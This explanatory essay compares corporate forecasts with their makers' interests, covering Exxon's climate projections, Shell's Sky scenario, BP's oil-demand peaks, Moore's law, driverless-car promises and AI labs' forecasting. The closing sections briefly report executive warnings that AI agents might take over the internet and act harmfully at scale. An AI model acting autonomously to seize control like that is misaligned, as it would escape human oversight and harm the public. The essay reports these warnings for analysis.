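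| Carbon dioxide at 600 parts per million instead of 450 | About 1.3°C more warming, from the 1982 projection | Chief executive Rex Tillerson, 2015: "We do not really know" what the difference would be |
| A coming ice age | Warming would overwhelm any natural cooling | Press release, 2001: in the 1970s, "people were concerned about global cooling" |

The scientists correctly predicted the detection of a human effect on global temperature. In 1995 the IPCC, the United Nations' panel of climate scientists, declared that it had found one.

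Exxon's scientists reported about as much uncertainty as other scientists did. Their projections had an average margin of 21 percent either way, compared with 16 percent for independent academics. Exxon's scientists never suggested that human-caused warming might not happen, but a 1988 internal memo proposed that the company "emphasize the uncertainty" in its public position.

The last of the seven memos dates from 1985, more than a decade before most of these statements. Company scientists published further projections in 1994, 1997 and 2003, and these were also close to what happened. Executives could therefore have known what their scientists expected without remembering every old briefing.

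### ExxonMobil's reply

ExxonMobil's spokesman, Todd Spitler, answered that "those who talk about how 'Exxon Knew' are wrong in their conclusions". He accused critics of presenting well-meant internal policy debates as a disinformation campaign, and said the company's understanding had developed along with that of other scientists (*Exxon scientists knew almost exactly how bad climate change would be*, Borenstein and Bussewitz, Associated Press, 2023). The company's research had led to nearly 150 papers and, according to Scientific American, Spitler said more than 50 of them were peer-reviewed and publicly available.

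Exxon did not keep its climate science secret. Five of the 12 documents with projections were published papers, and the highest score, 99 percent, went to a paper in a 1985 US Department of Energy volume. So selective publication explains only part of the gap between what the company projected privately and what it said publicly. Specialists could read the published projections, while newspaper readers and television audiences heard from the company's chief executives.

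The rest of the reply does little to defend the company. If Exxon's understanding kept pace with that of other scientists, its executives had no better reason than those scientists to call the models speculation. Donald Wuebbles, an atmospheric scientist who co-wrote two of the papers containing projections, told the Associated Press he was not surprised by what Exxon knew, but he objected that it had paid people to spread misinformation at the same time.

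The critics have interests too. Two of the study's three authors have helped with climate lawsuits, and Oreskes was once a paid consultant to a law firm that has sued ExxonMobil. This is little reason to doubt the scores, because the data and code are public. It matters more for the choice of quotations, since anyone can find a few bad statements in decades of speeches. Supran and Oreskes partly addressed this in 2017, when they analyzed a larger set of documents and found that most of Mobil's and ExxonMobil's public communications on climate change promoted doubt. ExxonMobil also defeated a New York case in 2019 that alleged it had misled people over climate change, according to the news report *Exxon accurately predicted global warming from 1970s*.

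The Exxon record shows that a company can employ accurate forecasters and still give the public an inaccurate message. Judging the scientists' forecasts separately from Raymond's speeches would have kept people from trusting the company too much or dismissing good forecasts.

### Algae on television

ExxonMobil's advertising for algae fuel shows a similar gap in a technology forecast. The evidence comes from *Investigation of Fossil Fuel Industry Disinformation* (Maloney and Khanna, 2022), a memo by two Democrats who led the House Oversight Committee's inquiry into oil companies. The company ran three television advertisements about algae between 2017 and 2019, at an estimated cost of $68 million. One showed vats of green liquid and a scientist who said that people might someday call her an "energy farmer".

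In September 2018 the company's vice president for corporate strategic planning had a draft investor presentation on its yearly energy outlook, with notes that described biofuels as "still decades away from the scale we need".

ExxonMobil's staff asked their advertising agency to remove lines implying that the technology already worked, and the finished advertisement placed the benefits "in the future". A viewer who read the text closely would have found nothing false. But "in the future" could mean five years or fifty, and viewers who saw the vats probably would not have guessed that it meant decades. If the vice president used the notes, investors got a much more useful forecast than television viewers did.

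### Was Sky a plan?

In March 2018 Shell published Sky, a scenario in which the world stops adding carbon dioxide to the atmosphere by 2070. Governments had agreed in Paris in 2015 to hold warming well below 2°C, and Shell's planners worked backward from that goal. Both scenarios they had published in 2013 led to far more warming.

In 2015 Shell's head of scenarios, Jeremy Bentham, told the website Carbon Brief that the company had internal scenarios that kept warming below 2°C, but that it might not be "helpful" to publish them (interview recalled in Evans, 2018, *Is Shell’s new climate scenario as ‘radical’ as it says?*). Shell was clearly publishing selectively, but it wasn't hiding what it expected, because Bentham also said that these futures had become less plausible.

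Critics called Sky self-serving because it had the world using oil and gas for decades. Evans compared it with 18 academic pathways that limited warming to a similar level. Sky had close to the highest total energy demand, and its emissions fell more slowly than in most of the pathways. But its oil demand was about average, and its solar power grew faster than in any other pathway. It also relied less than most on removing carbon dioxide from the air. Bentham said that Shell could "thrive" in this world, partly by selling electricity.

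In 2022 the House committee released documents in which Shell's staff discussed the Sky scenario. In June 2019 Gretchen Watkins, president of Shell's American company, received the American figures behind Sky and wrote that "if we can start using this publicly it might be useful", especially in Washington. The head of government relations expected people to ask how Shell itself would meet Sky's assumptions. A colleague answered that Sky did not necessarily represent what Shell recommended for the United States, but would show policymakers the scale of the challenge.

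That October, Helen O'Connor, who managed relations with outside groups, reminded a colleague that Sky was "not a Shell business plan". Under guidance from January 2020, employees were to avoid the word "will" unless they tied it to a scenario's conditions, and were never to imply that net-zero emissions were a Shell goal. The stated reason was that careless wording could expose the company to claims that it was greenwashing or misleading investors.

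Maloney and Khanna treat these messages as proof that Shell promoted a future it had no intention of pursuing. They also quote O'Connor as writing that Sky had "nothing to do with our business plans", but that phrase comes from an October 2020 email about a different scenario, for the United States. One of their main findings was already public. In the disclaimer on its *Paris Agreement and Sky scenario*, Shell said it had "no immediate plans to move to a net-zero emissions portfolio" over the next 10 to 20 years, and Evans quoted that sentence the week Sky came out.

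Shell's spokesman, Curtis Smith, responded in The Hill's *Internal documents cast doubt on Big Oil climate promises* that the guidance was out of date, because Shell had announced a net-zero pledge in April 2020, three months after the guidance circulated. He also said people widely understood that Shell's scenarios were neither predictions nor its current business plan.

His first answer is fair, but his second is hard to reconcile with O'Connor's October 2020 email, in which she worried that Shell could "easily confuse external stakeholders" by discussing its own climate ambition and a scenario together. A Dutch court also drew partly on the scenarios in 2021, when it ordered Shell to cut its net emissions to 45 percent below 2019 levels by 2030. An appeals court overturned the order in 2024.

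The emails show that Shell did not plan to act as though Sky would happen, but they don't give the probability that its analysts put on Sky. They therefore can't show whether Shell's private expectations differed from its public ones the way Exxon's did.

### Do the scenarios keep their climate promises?

Outsiders can check a company's claim that a scenario would meet a climate goal. For its Sky scenario, Shell turned to researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), who estimated a 50 percent chance of keeping warming below 1.75°C. In *Meeting the Goals of the Paris Agreement*, Paltsev, Sokolov and colleagues (2018) disclosed that Shell had given their program $100,000 and that one of them worked on Shell's scenarios team. MIT took responsibility for the conclusions.

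In *Institutional decarbonization scenarios evaluated against the Paris Agreement 1.5 °C goal*, Brecha, Ganti and colleagues (2022) used one method to test six scenarios from Shell, BP, the Norwegian oil company Equinor and the International Energy Agency, which advises governments. Most stopped by 2050 and counted only some greenhouse gases. The researchers extended them to 2100, estimated the missing gases from patterns in academic scenarios, and ran the results through a simple climate model with 600 different settings.

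To pass, a scenario had to do three things:

- never have more than a 66 percent chance of exceeding 1.5°C, and end the century with at least an even chance of being below it
- keep close to a 90 percent chance of staying below 2°C throughout
- balance greenhouse gas emissions with removals after 2050

Only the IEA's Net Zero scenario passed. Shell claimed that Sky 1.5, its 2021 successor to Sky, would bring warming back to 1.5°C by 2100, but Brecha and colleagues found a 60 percent chance that warming would still be above that level. BP's Net Zero scenario did end the century at 1.5°C, as BP had claimed, but warming exceeded that level by too much earlier in the century for the scenario to pass.

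The oil companies' scenarios mostly failed because they retained more fossil fuel use than academic scenarios that meet the goal. Critics would expect this from oil companies, but another scenario from the IEA, which sells no oil, also failed. The companies' scenarios were not pessimistic about renewables. Wind and solar supplied 60 to 65 percent of electricity in 2050 in Sky 1.5 and BP's Net Zero, compared with about 45 percent in the academic scenarios, whose models have tended to underestimate these sources.

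None of this measures forecasting skill, because the researchers compared scenarios with a goal and with each other, not with what happened. Bentham joked in 2018 that some of Shell's earlier scenarios, unlike the IEA's, had included the kind of growth that solar power later achieved. To measure Shell's accuracy on solar, someone would have to compare the solar figures in all its scenarios with actual growth.

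### BP changes its strategy and its forecast

BP's yearly *Energy Outlook* gives dates for when the world's demand for oil will peak. The dates have moved, and so has BP's strategy.

On August 4, 2020, during the pandemic, BP announced that it would change from an oil company into an "integrated energy company". Its *Energy Outlook* followed in September. *The clean energy claims of BP, Chevron, ExxonMobil and Shell* (2022) notes that BP suggested in 2020 that oil demand might already have peaked. In February 2023, the company scaled back its planned cuts in oil and gas production. The 2024 *Outlook* still put the peak in 2025, according to Upstream's *BP forecasts global oil demand will peak in 2025*. In February 2025, BP announced that it would spend more on oil and gas and less on renewables. That September, its economists moved the peak to 2030 at the earliest.

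In both 2020 and 2025, BP announced its new strategy before it published the new forecast. Each forecast also suited the strategy, since a company leaving oil wants investors to expect demand to fall, and a company returning to oil wants them to expect growth. But BP's economists would normally brief the directors before publishing, so an unpublished forecast may have led the directors to change the strategy. The 2024 edition is also evidence against the idea that the economists fitted their forecasts to the strategy, because it still projected an early peak in oil demand more than a year after BP had begun returning to oil.

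Events could explain both changes. The pandemic cut travel in 2020, and people reasonably wondered whether all of it would come back. Transport Topics' *BP in Reversal Says Oil Demand Will Rise Through 2030* reports that BP's reasons in 2025 included rising consumption in emerging markets, slow gains in energy efficiency and geopolitical tension. BP's main scenario also assumes existing policies and pledges, as BNN Bloomberg's *BP postpones oil demand peak prediction to 2030 from 2025* (2025) explains, so it should change when government policies change.

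If events were responsible, other forecasters should have changed their forecasts too, and some did. Argus Media's *TotalEnergies pushes peak oil demand back by a decade* (2025) reports that the French oil company moved its forecast of peak oil demand from 2030 to 2040. OPEC raised its long-term forecast for the third year in a row, according to S&P Global's *OPEC hikes 2050 oil demand forecast again* (2026). TotalEnergies and OPEC's members produce oil, so they might share BP's interest as well as its information. Rystad Energy, the research firm that published *Oil demand outlook* (2026), has less at stake because it sells analysis, not oil. The table also includes Aker BP (2026), a Norwegian producer partly owned by BP that publishes its own outlook.

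| Forecaster | Published | Peak in oil demand | Demand, in millions of barrels a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| BP | September 2025 | 2030 at the earliest | 103.4 in 2030 |
| TotalEnergies | November 2025 | 2040 | 107 in 2030, 98 in 2050 |
| Aker BP | February 2026 | Not before 2035 | About 112 in 2035 |
| OPEC | June 2026 | None by 2050 | 124.1 in 2050 |
| Rystad Energy | September 2026 | 2030 | 107.5 in 2030, 88 in 2050 |

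BP's new date matches Rystad's, and its figure for 2030 is the lowest of the three in the table. Forecasters count slightly different fuels, so growth rates are a fairer comparison, and BP's also looks modest. It expected demand to rise by 1.2 percent between 2025 and 2030, while TotalEnergies expected about 4 percent between 2024 and 2030. If BP's economists raised their forecast to justify the company's return to oil, they don't appear to have raised it by much.

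The date of the peak also makes the change look larger than it was. When forecast demand is almost flat, a small revision can move the peak by years. TotalEnergies moved its peak by a decade but kept its height at 108 million barrels a day.

Producers' interests may influence longer-range forecasts more. TotalEnergies and OPEC both forecast more demand in 2050 than Rystad does, with OPEC's figure 41 percent higher than Rystad's. Some of that difference comes from assumptions. TotalEnergies, for example, assumes no major shifts in policy or technology after 2030, which suits an oil company but is also a common way to build a baseline.

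BP made a less prominent change in 2025 that is harder to check than the date of the peak. Argus Media's *Weak energy efficiency could add 6mn b/d by 2035* (2025) reports that the new *Outlook* replaced the Net Zero scenario with one called "Below 2°", in which carbon emissions fall by about 90 percent by 2050. BP's economists may have decided that net zero by 2050 was no longer plausible after another few years of high emissions. The change also meant that BP did not have to publish the scenario in which oil did worst a few months after the company had turned back to oil.

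## Can a technology company make its own forecast come true?

A technology forecast can be self-fulfilling when the engineers who make it, along with their competitors, do the work that decides the result. BP's economists, by contrast, can do little about how much oil the world will burn in 2030. The usual example of a self-fulfilling forecast is Moore's law, the prediction that the number of components on a microchip will keep doubling at regular intervals. Leaders at Google and Tesla also made predictions about the driverless cars their own engineers were building, but missed most of their dates.

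### What Moore predicted

In 1965 the magazine *Electronics* asked Gordon Moore, head of research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, to predict the next ten years of his industry. Moore based his forecast, *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965), on cost. Putting more components on a chip made each component cheaper because they shared one package. But a more complex chip was also more likely to contain a defect, and beyond some point the cost of discarded chips outweighed the saving. In 1965 the cost per component was lowest on chips with about 50 components. That number had roughly doubled every year, and Moore expected it to keep doubling for at least ten years, reaching 65,000 in 1975.

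Gordon Moore based his forecast on only five data points, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*. Mollick (2006) adds in *Establishing Moore's Law* that the last point was a product Fairchild had not yet released. Yet a memory chip due for release in 1975 had almost 65,000 components, about as many as Moore had forecast.

Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, separated the causes of the growth in components per chip. Since 1959 the largest chips had grown about 20 times in area, and finer lines had fitted 32 times as many components into the same space, which together gave a 640-fold increase. The number of components had risen about 65,000-fold, and Moore credited the remaining factor of about 100 to clever design. He thought designers had nearly exhausted this source, because a new kind of memory, the charge-coupled device, wasted almost no space. Larger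 chips and finer lines alone had given one doubling every 21 months over the 16 years. Moore forecast a doubling about every two years by the end of the decade.

Moore was roughly right, but partly for the wrong reason. Mollick reports that charge-coupled memories failed because natural background radiation disturbed them. Growth slowed almost at once, rather than by 1980 as Moore had predicted, so chips had fewer components than he expected, although the doubling time did settle near two years.

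The version people quote most often, a doubling every 18 months, appears in neither paper. *Moore's Law and the Economics of Semiconductor Price Trends* (Flamm, 2004) describes it as the average of Moore's two forecasts. Over ten years, doubling every year multiplies the number of components by 1,024, doubling every 18 months by about 100, and doubling every two years by 32.

Mollick argues that Moore's law looks so accurate because people kept revising it to fit the industry. Moore also plotted only chips that came close to the limit of what factories could make, and he left 1965 to 1968 blank because he could find no such chips from those years. In 1977 his Intel co-founder, Robert Noyce, reprinted the graph in *Science* with a label that no longer mentioned this restriction, so readers saw what looked like almost twenty years of unbroken growth.

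The prediction suited Moore's employers. In 1965 many of Fairchild's potential customers still built circuits from separate parts, and they had more reason to switch to integrated circuits if they expected them to become much cheaper. *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (2020), a history of the law at Fairchild and Intel, argues that Moore designed it partly to sell chips and outcompete other firms. Moore remembered it as a more casual exercise. In a 2005 interview he told Mollick that he didn't think anybody had planned their business around his 1975 forecast.

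If his memory is right, the forecast can't have caused the fastest growth, because component counts doubled every year before 1975 and more slowly after the law became famous. But the later growth was steadier. Mollick plotted 43 memory chips from the late 1970s to the mid-1990s and found that their component density doubled about every 26 months throughout.

### How the trend became a schedule

Flamm describes Moore's law through the 1980s as a "self-reinforcing expectations mechanism". Each chip maker expected its competitors to release new chips on the schedule the law implied, so it planned to do the same. If its competitors had been slow, it might have earned more by releasing chips more slowly. In an interview quoted in Schaller's *The Origin, Nature, and Implications of "Moore's Law"* (1996), Moore said companies knew they would fall behind if they left the curve, "so it sort of drives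 itself".

Companies that left the curve did suffer. Around 1980, American manufacturers tried to get ahead by using experimental techniques in their 64K memory chips, and ran into delays. Japanese companies, which had just finished a research program with 40 percent government funding, upgraded their existing designs and reached the market almost two years earlier. The cost of making each chip falls quickly as production grows, so latecomers had to match low prices while their own costs were still high. By 1983, Japanese companies had three-fourths of the world market for this type of memory. Mollick writes that in earlier years the American delays would simply have postponed the whole generation of chips.

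This episode is better evidence for the influence of competition than of a forecast. Companies competing to sell the next memory chip would have taken sales from a slow rival even if Moore had never published his prediction.

The forecast probably mattered more to the suppliers. A chip maker can't move to finer lines until other companies have developed the machines and materials, and those companies have to start years ahead. Suppose a toolmaker must spend $100 million to develop a machine that will bring in $300 million if chip makers are ready for it and nothing if they aren't. The investment is worthwhile only if the chance they'll be ready is above one in three. If a public schedule raises the toolmaker's estimate of that chance from 25 to 50 percent, it will build the machine, and chip makers can count on having it.

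American companies began to write such schedules together in 1987, in workshops for Sematech, their new research consortium. In *International Technology Roadmaps* (2004), Spencer and Seidel, who both worked at Sematech, describe how the process grew. In 1991 a government advisory committee held a workshop on producing lines 0.12 microns wide by 2000, about one generation ahead of the expected pace. People in the industry generally thought this was possible but questioned whether it was worth the money.

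The next year the industry's trade association held its own workshop, led by Moore, who was by then chairman of Intel. About 200 people from companies, universities and government split into 11 groups, each covering a subject such as chip design or lithography, the printing of circuit patterns. Each group worked out what its field would have to achieve for each generation of chips up to 2007. They also divided up the cost of processing a wafer, the silicon disk from which chips are cut, and allotted 35 percent to lithography. The association gave the roadmap away, and many organizations used it to set their own development plans.

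For the 1994 edition, the organizers assumed that the number of components on a chip would keep quadrupling every three years until 2010. Many experts doubted this, but the assumption stayed because nobody could agree on a slower rate. By then Moore's law served as both a forecast and an instruction, because the organizers listed what suppliers would have to do to continue the trend and distributed the list to them.

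This kind of cooperation among competitors could have run into antitrust law. Flamm thinks a 1984 act that partly exempted registered research consortia probably played an important role.

The 1992 schedule called for 0.18-micron lines in 2001 and 0.12-micron lines in 2004. Chip makers were two or three years early, reaching 0.18 microns in 1999 and 0.13 in 2001. The 1999 edition forecast that they would slow down again, but they didn't. Companies evidently did not feel bound by a published date when they saw an advantage in beating it. Flamm says it may be impossible to tell how much of the acceleration came from coordinating the research and how much from announcing specific targets that suppliers believed.

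### What the law needed, and when it slipped

Belief alone could not have kept this going for decades. Moore pointed out in 1975 that the lines on chips were still far wider than any limit set by atomic structure. Smaller components also made chips faster and more reliable while using less power, so engineers faced far fewer trade-offs than in most other technologies.

Each generation also had to pay for the next. Flamm shows why it usually could with a simple identity:

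cost per component = cost per area of silicon × area of chip / components per chip

If the number of components on a chip quadruples and the chip's area doubles every three years, while the cost of processing a square centimeter of good silicon stays the same, the cost per component halves every three years. That is a fall of about 21 percent a year. Actual prices fell faster, by roughly 30 percent a year for both memory chips and microprocessors between 1974 and 1995.

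Customers could use whatever chips the factories produced. Schaller cites Nathan Myhrvold of Microsoft, who found that the company's word processor had grown from 27,000 lines of code in its first version to about 2 million. Software that large needed better chips, which gave people who bought it a reason to replace their computers.

The pace slowed in the 2010s. In July 2015 Brian Krzanich, then Intel's chief executive, told investors that the time between generations had stretched to about two and a half years. Intel's next generation took much longer than that to reach full production. *Measuring Moore's Law* (Flamm, 2021) also finds that prices fell more slowly for the products that sell in the highest volumes, including memory chips. The engineering had become too hard and expensive to do on schedule, even though companies, especially Intel, still believed in the law and the whole industry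 had a strong reason to keep to it.

People in the industry disagree about whether Moore's Law has ended, and their answers tend to suit their companies. Every's *The End of Moore's Law?* (2023) reports that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in September 2022 that "Moore's Law is dead" and that falling chip prices were "a story of the past". Nvidia was then selling expensive new graphics cards. The same month, Intel's chief executive, Pat Gelsinger, insisted that the law still held while he was trying to persuade investors and customers that Intel could catch up.

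### Driverless cars

Moore's 1965 article also predicted "automatic controls for automobiles" but gave no date. Half a century later, leaders at Google and Tesla predicted when such controls would arrive.

| Date | Who | Promise | What existed by the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2012 | Sergey Brin, co-founder of Google | Ordinary people would experience driverless cars within five years | Waymo, the company formed from Google's project, gave rides to invited families near Phoenix, with an employee at the wheel |
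| March 2015 | Chris Urmson, head of Google's project | His team was committed to making sure that his 11-year-old son would not need a driver's license in four and a half years | Waymo ran a small taxi service in Phoenix suburbs, usually with an employee at the wheel |
| October 2016 | Elon Musk, chief executive of Tesla | A Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 | Tesla had not made the trip |
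| April 2019 | Musk | Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020 | Tesla had no robotaxis, only driver assistance that the driver had to supervise |

The table can't give a success rate because it lists famous promises, and people remember the ones that failed. But all four promises predicted dates that were too early, which suited companies that wanted to attract customers, engineers and investors.

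Customers, companies and investors did put money into self-driving cars, as sociologists who study expectations would predict. From October 2016 Tesla sold buyers a "Full Self-Driving" option that did not yet exist. General Motors spent more than $10 billion on its robotaxi company, Cruise, before it stopped funding the service in December 2024. Waymo raised $2.25 billion from outside investors in early 2020, and that October it opened driverless rides to the public in the Phoenix suburbs. But Google had started its project in 2009, three years before Brin's promise, so it is hard to say how much the public promises contributed.

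Waymo now gives more than half a million rides a week, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026). The company calculates that its cars had 82 percent fewer crashes with injuries than comparable human drivers across more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026. It operates in 13 areas and had allowed freeway driving in five of them, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). On November 11, 2026, California barred its driverless cars from freeways after three of them entered a closed construction zone and another tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year.

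A forecast with a date is wrong if the event hasn't happened by then, but it is fair to call it late if the event later happens in roughly the promised form. Brin's forecast was late in this sense. Members of the public could ride in a car with nobody at the wheel after eight years instead of five, though at first only around Phoenix. Urmson's target is late at best, since most American teenagers still live where they need a driver's license.

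Calling Musk's forecast of a million robotaxis "late" greatly understates how wrong it was. If Waymo's half a million weekly rides in 2026 were spread over a million cars, each car would give one ride every two weeks. Tesla began a small robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in the passenger seat. The delay mattered to people who had acted on the promises. A driver who paid for self-driving in 2016 may well have sold the car before Tesla could deliver the feature.

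The answer also depends on what counts as driverless. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo's service "is not autonomous driving", because remote staff can help when a car runs into trouble. Someone using a strict definition could therefore judge even Brin's forecast wrong.

### When does publishing a forecast help?

Chip makers and carmakers both had money, able engineers and a public deadline, but the chip makers also knew what the next step was. They could measure the width of a line in the laboratory, see how much narrower it had to be, and divide the work among suppliers. In 2012, nobody could list everything a car would have to handle before it could drive alone, and 14 years later construction zones still caused trouble.

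Partial progress was also worth much more in chips than in self-driving cars. A company that doubled the number of components on a chip could sell that chip even if the next doubling never came. A robotaxi that needs an employee at the wheel costs more to run than an ordinary taxi, so robotaxi companies depended on investors to fund them until the cars could drive without one. Carmakers, however, could sell driver assistance in the meantime, as Tesla did.

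A published date is most useful when several companies have to be ready at the same time and none wants to invest alone. It has to be close enough to plan for, and people have to believe it, which is easier if earlier dates were met. Tesla designed much of its own hardware and software, so it could have set the same deadline in a private memo. Publishing it helped Tesla mainly by attracting buyers and investors.

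Lists of predictions like IBM's "5 in 5" are good publicity, but they do little to make the predictions come true because they don't give anyone a specific task. From 2006, IBM regularly named five changes it expected within five years. The list published in December 2011 included predictions that people would never need a password again and that the digital divide would cease to exist. Neither had happened by the end of 2016. To get rid of passwords, thousands of websites and software companies would have had to adopt a replacement, and IBM's press release gave them no schedule and no reason to expect that others would switch.

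A company can meet a target through effort or by choosing an easy one, so meeting it is weak evidence that the company forecasts well. Chip makers reached 0.18 microns two years ahead of the date in their 1992 roadmap. This was a success for engineers who had treated the date as a target, but it also meant that the date was wrong by two years as a forecast. The same distinction between targets and forecasts applies to OpenAI's dated target for automating its own research.

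Predictions about things a company does not control are better evidence of forecasting skill. In his 1965 article, Moore predicted home computers and portable communications equipment, which Fairchild could not have brought about by itself because they depended on many other companies and on what the public would buy. He was right about both, but he gave no dates.

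## Who makes forecasts inside AI labs, and what do the labs stand to gain?

Like the chip makers before them, AI labs forecast a technology that they are building. They employ researchers to study its future, but their best-known forecasts come from their chief executives, in essays and interviews.

In March 2026 Anthropic opened a corporate foresight unit, the Anthropic Institute, under company co-founder Jack Clark. It began with about 30 people from three existing teams, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches internal think tank to study AI's impact on society*. The Frontier Red Team tests the limits of what the company's models can do, Societal Impacts studies how people use AI, and Economic Research tracks AI's effects on jobs. The Institute also started work on forecasting AI progress. In its announcement, Anthropic promised candid reports and pointed out that the staff would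 have information that only the builders of the most advanced systems have. That gives them an advantage over BT's futurologists, who mostly based their predictions on news of other people's research.

In the same announcement, Anthropic predicted "far more dramatic progress" in the next two years and wrote that extremely powerful AI was coming "far sooner than many think". The Institute's forecasters began work after their employer had published its own forecast. They may well agree with it, but people who disagree are less likely to apply for the jobs.

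Anthropic announced a larger public policy team at the same time, with a first office in Washington. That team has its own head and handles subjects on which the company already has a position, such as export controls. The separation gives the Institute's researchers some protection, though legislators will hear from both groups. Clark's seniority both helps and hurts the researchers. Managers can't easily ignore him because the founders largely control Anthropic through a special class of share, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the company's prospectus. But as a founder, Clark is also among the people with the most to gain from the company's success.

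OpenAI's nearest equivalent is its economic research team. Some of the team's work began in Miles Brundage's AGI Readiness group. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do.) When Brundage left in October 2024, OpenAI disbanded the group and gave its economic research to Ronnie Chatterji (Fortune, 2024), whom it had named its first chief economist that week (OpenAI, 2024). Brundage wrote in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next* that he wanted more independence and more freedom to publish, and he listed forecasting AI progress among his interests. OpenAI now also brings in academic economists part-time to lead their own research, which should make it harder for the company to choose every question.

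### Essays, interviews and a petition

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, publishes long essays on a personal website. In January 2026 he wrote that AI's growing role in its own development "may be only 1–2 years away" from the point where one generation of AI builds the next by itself (quoted in Lockwood, *From The Adolescence of Technology by Dario Amodei*). In the same essay he cautioned that AI "may simply not advance anywhere near as fast as I imagine" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *On The Adolescence of Technology*). In September he warned that within six to 12 months AI might be able to lead a swarm of agents that could take over the entire internet (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*).

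The Institute's researchers may not stand behind these dates. A chief executive can consult the foresight staff, overrule them or never ask them, and readers can seldom tell from a first-person essay which happened.

Employees have also made predictions. In July 2026, 1,386 people at several AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which stated that the leading companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research". They asked the US government to help develop ways to slow that work down if necessary. The statement shows that the belief extends well beyond a few executives. But the signers all chose to work in this industry, so agreement among so many of them is weaker evidence than it might seem.

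### Which forecasts would suit a lab?

A lab that is raising money benefits if investors expect fast progress, because they are paying for profits it has yet to earn. Anthropic sold its shares to the public in November 2026 and raised $81 billion, the most in any initial public offering (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). In Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, fast progress was central to the business. Anthropic planned to have AI improve AI, and expected to lose to its rivals if this failed. Google DeepMind has less need to persuade investors directly, because it belongs to Alphabet, which still has a large advertising business. Forecasts of fast progress also help any lab hire, since ambitious researchers want to be where the breakthroughs will happen.

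Contracts for computing power give AI labs mixed incentives when they make forecasts. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that Anthropic has committed about $750 billion to them. Some of the contracts require minimum payments even if demand falls, and customers can cut their usage quickly. Executives therefore have a strong reason to want an accurate forecast before they sign. Once they have signed, they also need lenders and shareholders to believe a forecast of fast progress.

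These contracts are better evidence of what a lab believes than an essay is, but a lab that orders cautiously may still expect fast progress. Suppose a lab sees a 60 percent chance of selling $200 billion of services next year and a 40 percent chance of selling only $60 billion. If it buys $150 billion of computing, it gains $50 billion in the first case and loses $90 billion in the second. On average it loses $6 billion, although it thinks fast progress is more likely than not. This example bears on the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, where Amodei predicted "a country of geniuses in a data center" within a few years and was asked whether Anthropic was buying too little computing for someone who believed that.

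Other interests favor slower or milder forecasts. Legislators who expect little to change have less reason to write new rules. If a lab predicts a specific harm, an injured person can more easily argue in court that the lab saw it coming. Labs have also promised to take extra precautions once their models reach certain abilities, so they save money by finding that a model has not reached them. Anthropic nonetheless said in the autumn of 2026 that AI was speeding up its research enough to meet its own threshold, according to *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). But investors could read the same statement as good news.

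A lab that wants regulation has a reason to make its forecasts alarming. New rules may restrict its competitors more than itself, and export controls on chips hold back its Chinese rivals. Amodei's essays usually combine predictions with policy requests. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared political institutions to Treebeard, the tree creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. Someone who sincerely expected AI to move that much faster than governments would make the same requests, so the combination doesn't prove anything about his motive. Some of his requests would also be expensive for Anthropic. In November he opposed weakening AI companies' liability for harm and wanted states to stay free to pass stricter laws in most areas.

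| Interest | Forecast it favors | Main audience |
|---|---|---|
| Raising money | Fast progress | Investors |
| Hiring | Fast progress that a new employee could influence | Researchers |
| Paying for computing already on order | Fast growth in demand | Lenders and shareholders |
| Avoiding regulation | Slow progress, or fast progress with little danger | Legislators |
| Limiting liability | Little danger, or nothing specific | Courts |
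| Avoiding the lab's own safety thresholds | Slow progress in dangerous abilities | Evaluators |
| Getting rules that bind rivals | Fast and dangerous progress | Legislators |

Almost any forecast helps a lab with some audience, so it is fairest to ask which forecast would have helped it with the readers a particular statement addressed.

A lab that has to address both investors and legislators benefits from forecasting fast progress whose dangers good management can control. Amodei (2026) comes close to this view in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, where he wrote that the risks can never be zero, but "with the right choices, we can make them very small". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complained that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it, and that Anthropic's strategy makes no sense without it. Amodei answers that this belief led to the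 founding of Anthropic. If so, the company's interests can't have created the belief, though they would make it hard to give up.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic published its prospectus on October 26, 2026. The risk section takes up 93 of the 335 pages, and Mills counts 69,800 words in it, compared with 15,600 in the same part of Meta's filing. Shareholders can sue over a misleading prospectus, so a company's lawyers normally want every serious risk in it. The section's length shows how careful the lawyers were and is a poor guide to how worried the executives are.

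The prospectus and Amodei's statements cover many of the same dangers. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes several of the passages below.

| Subject | Amodei's essays and public statements | Anthropic's prospectus |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | A 10 to 25 percent chance that AI destroys humanity | AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" |
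| AI acting alone | Agents might be able to take over the internet within 6 to 12 months | AI could "take harmful actions independently and at scale" |
| Speed | AI may build its successor in one to two years | Abilities may "advance more rapidly" than safety measures |

In these passages the prospectus describes dangers as serious as those in the essays but gives no dates or probabilities. Readers can check the internet forecast in September 2027, but they could not prove a statement about what "could pose" a danger wrong.

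Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus plays down both the danger and how much Anthropic would pay to reduce it. He notes that it treats most problems with AI's goals as ordinary business matters. But lawyers would want vague wording even if the executives were certain. Before the filing came out, The State of AI, a website about the industry, argued that a frank account of the danger would give hostile lawyers a signed admission, while a mild one would contradict what a senior safety researcher at the company had said publicly.

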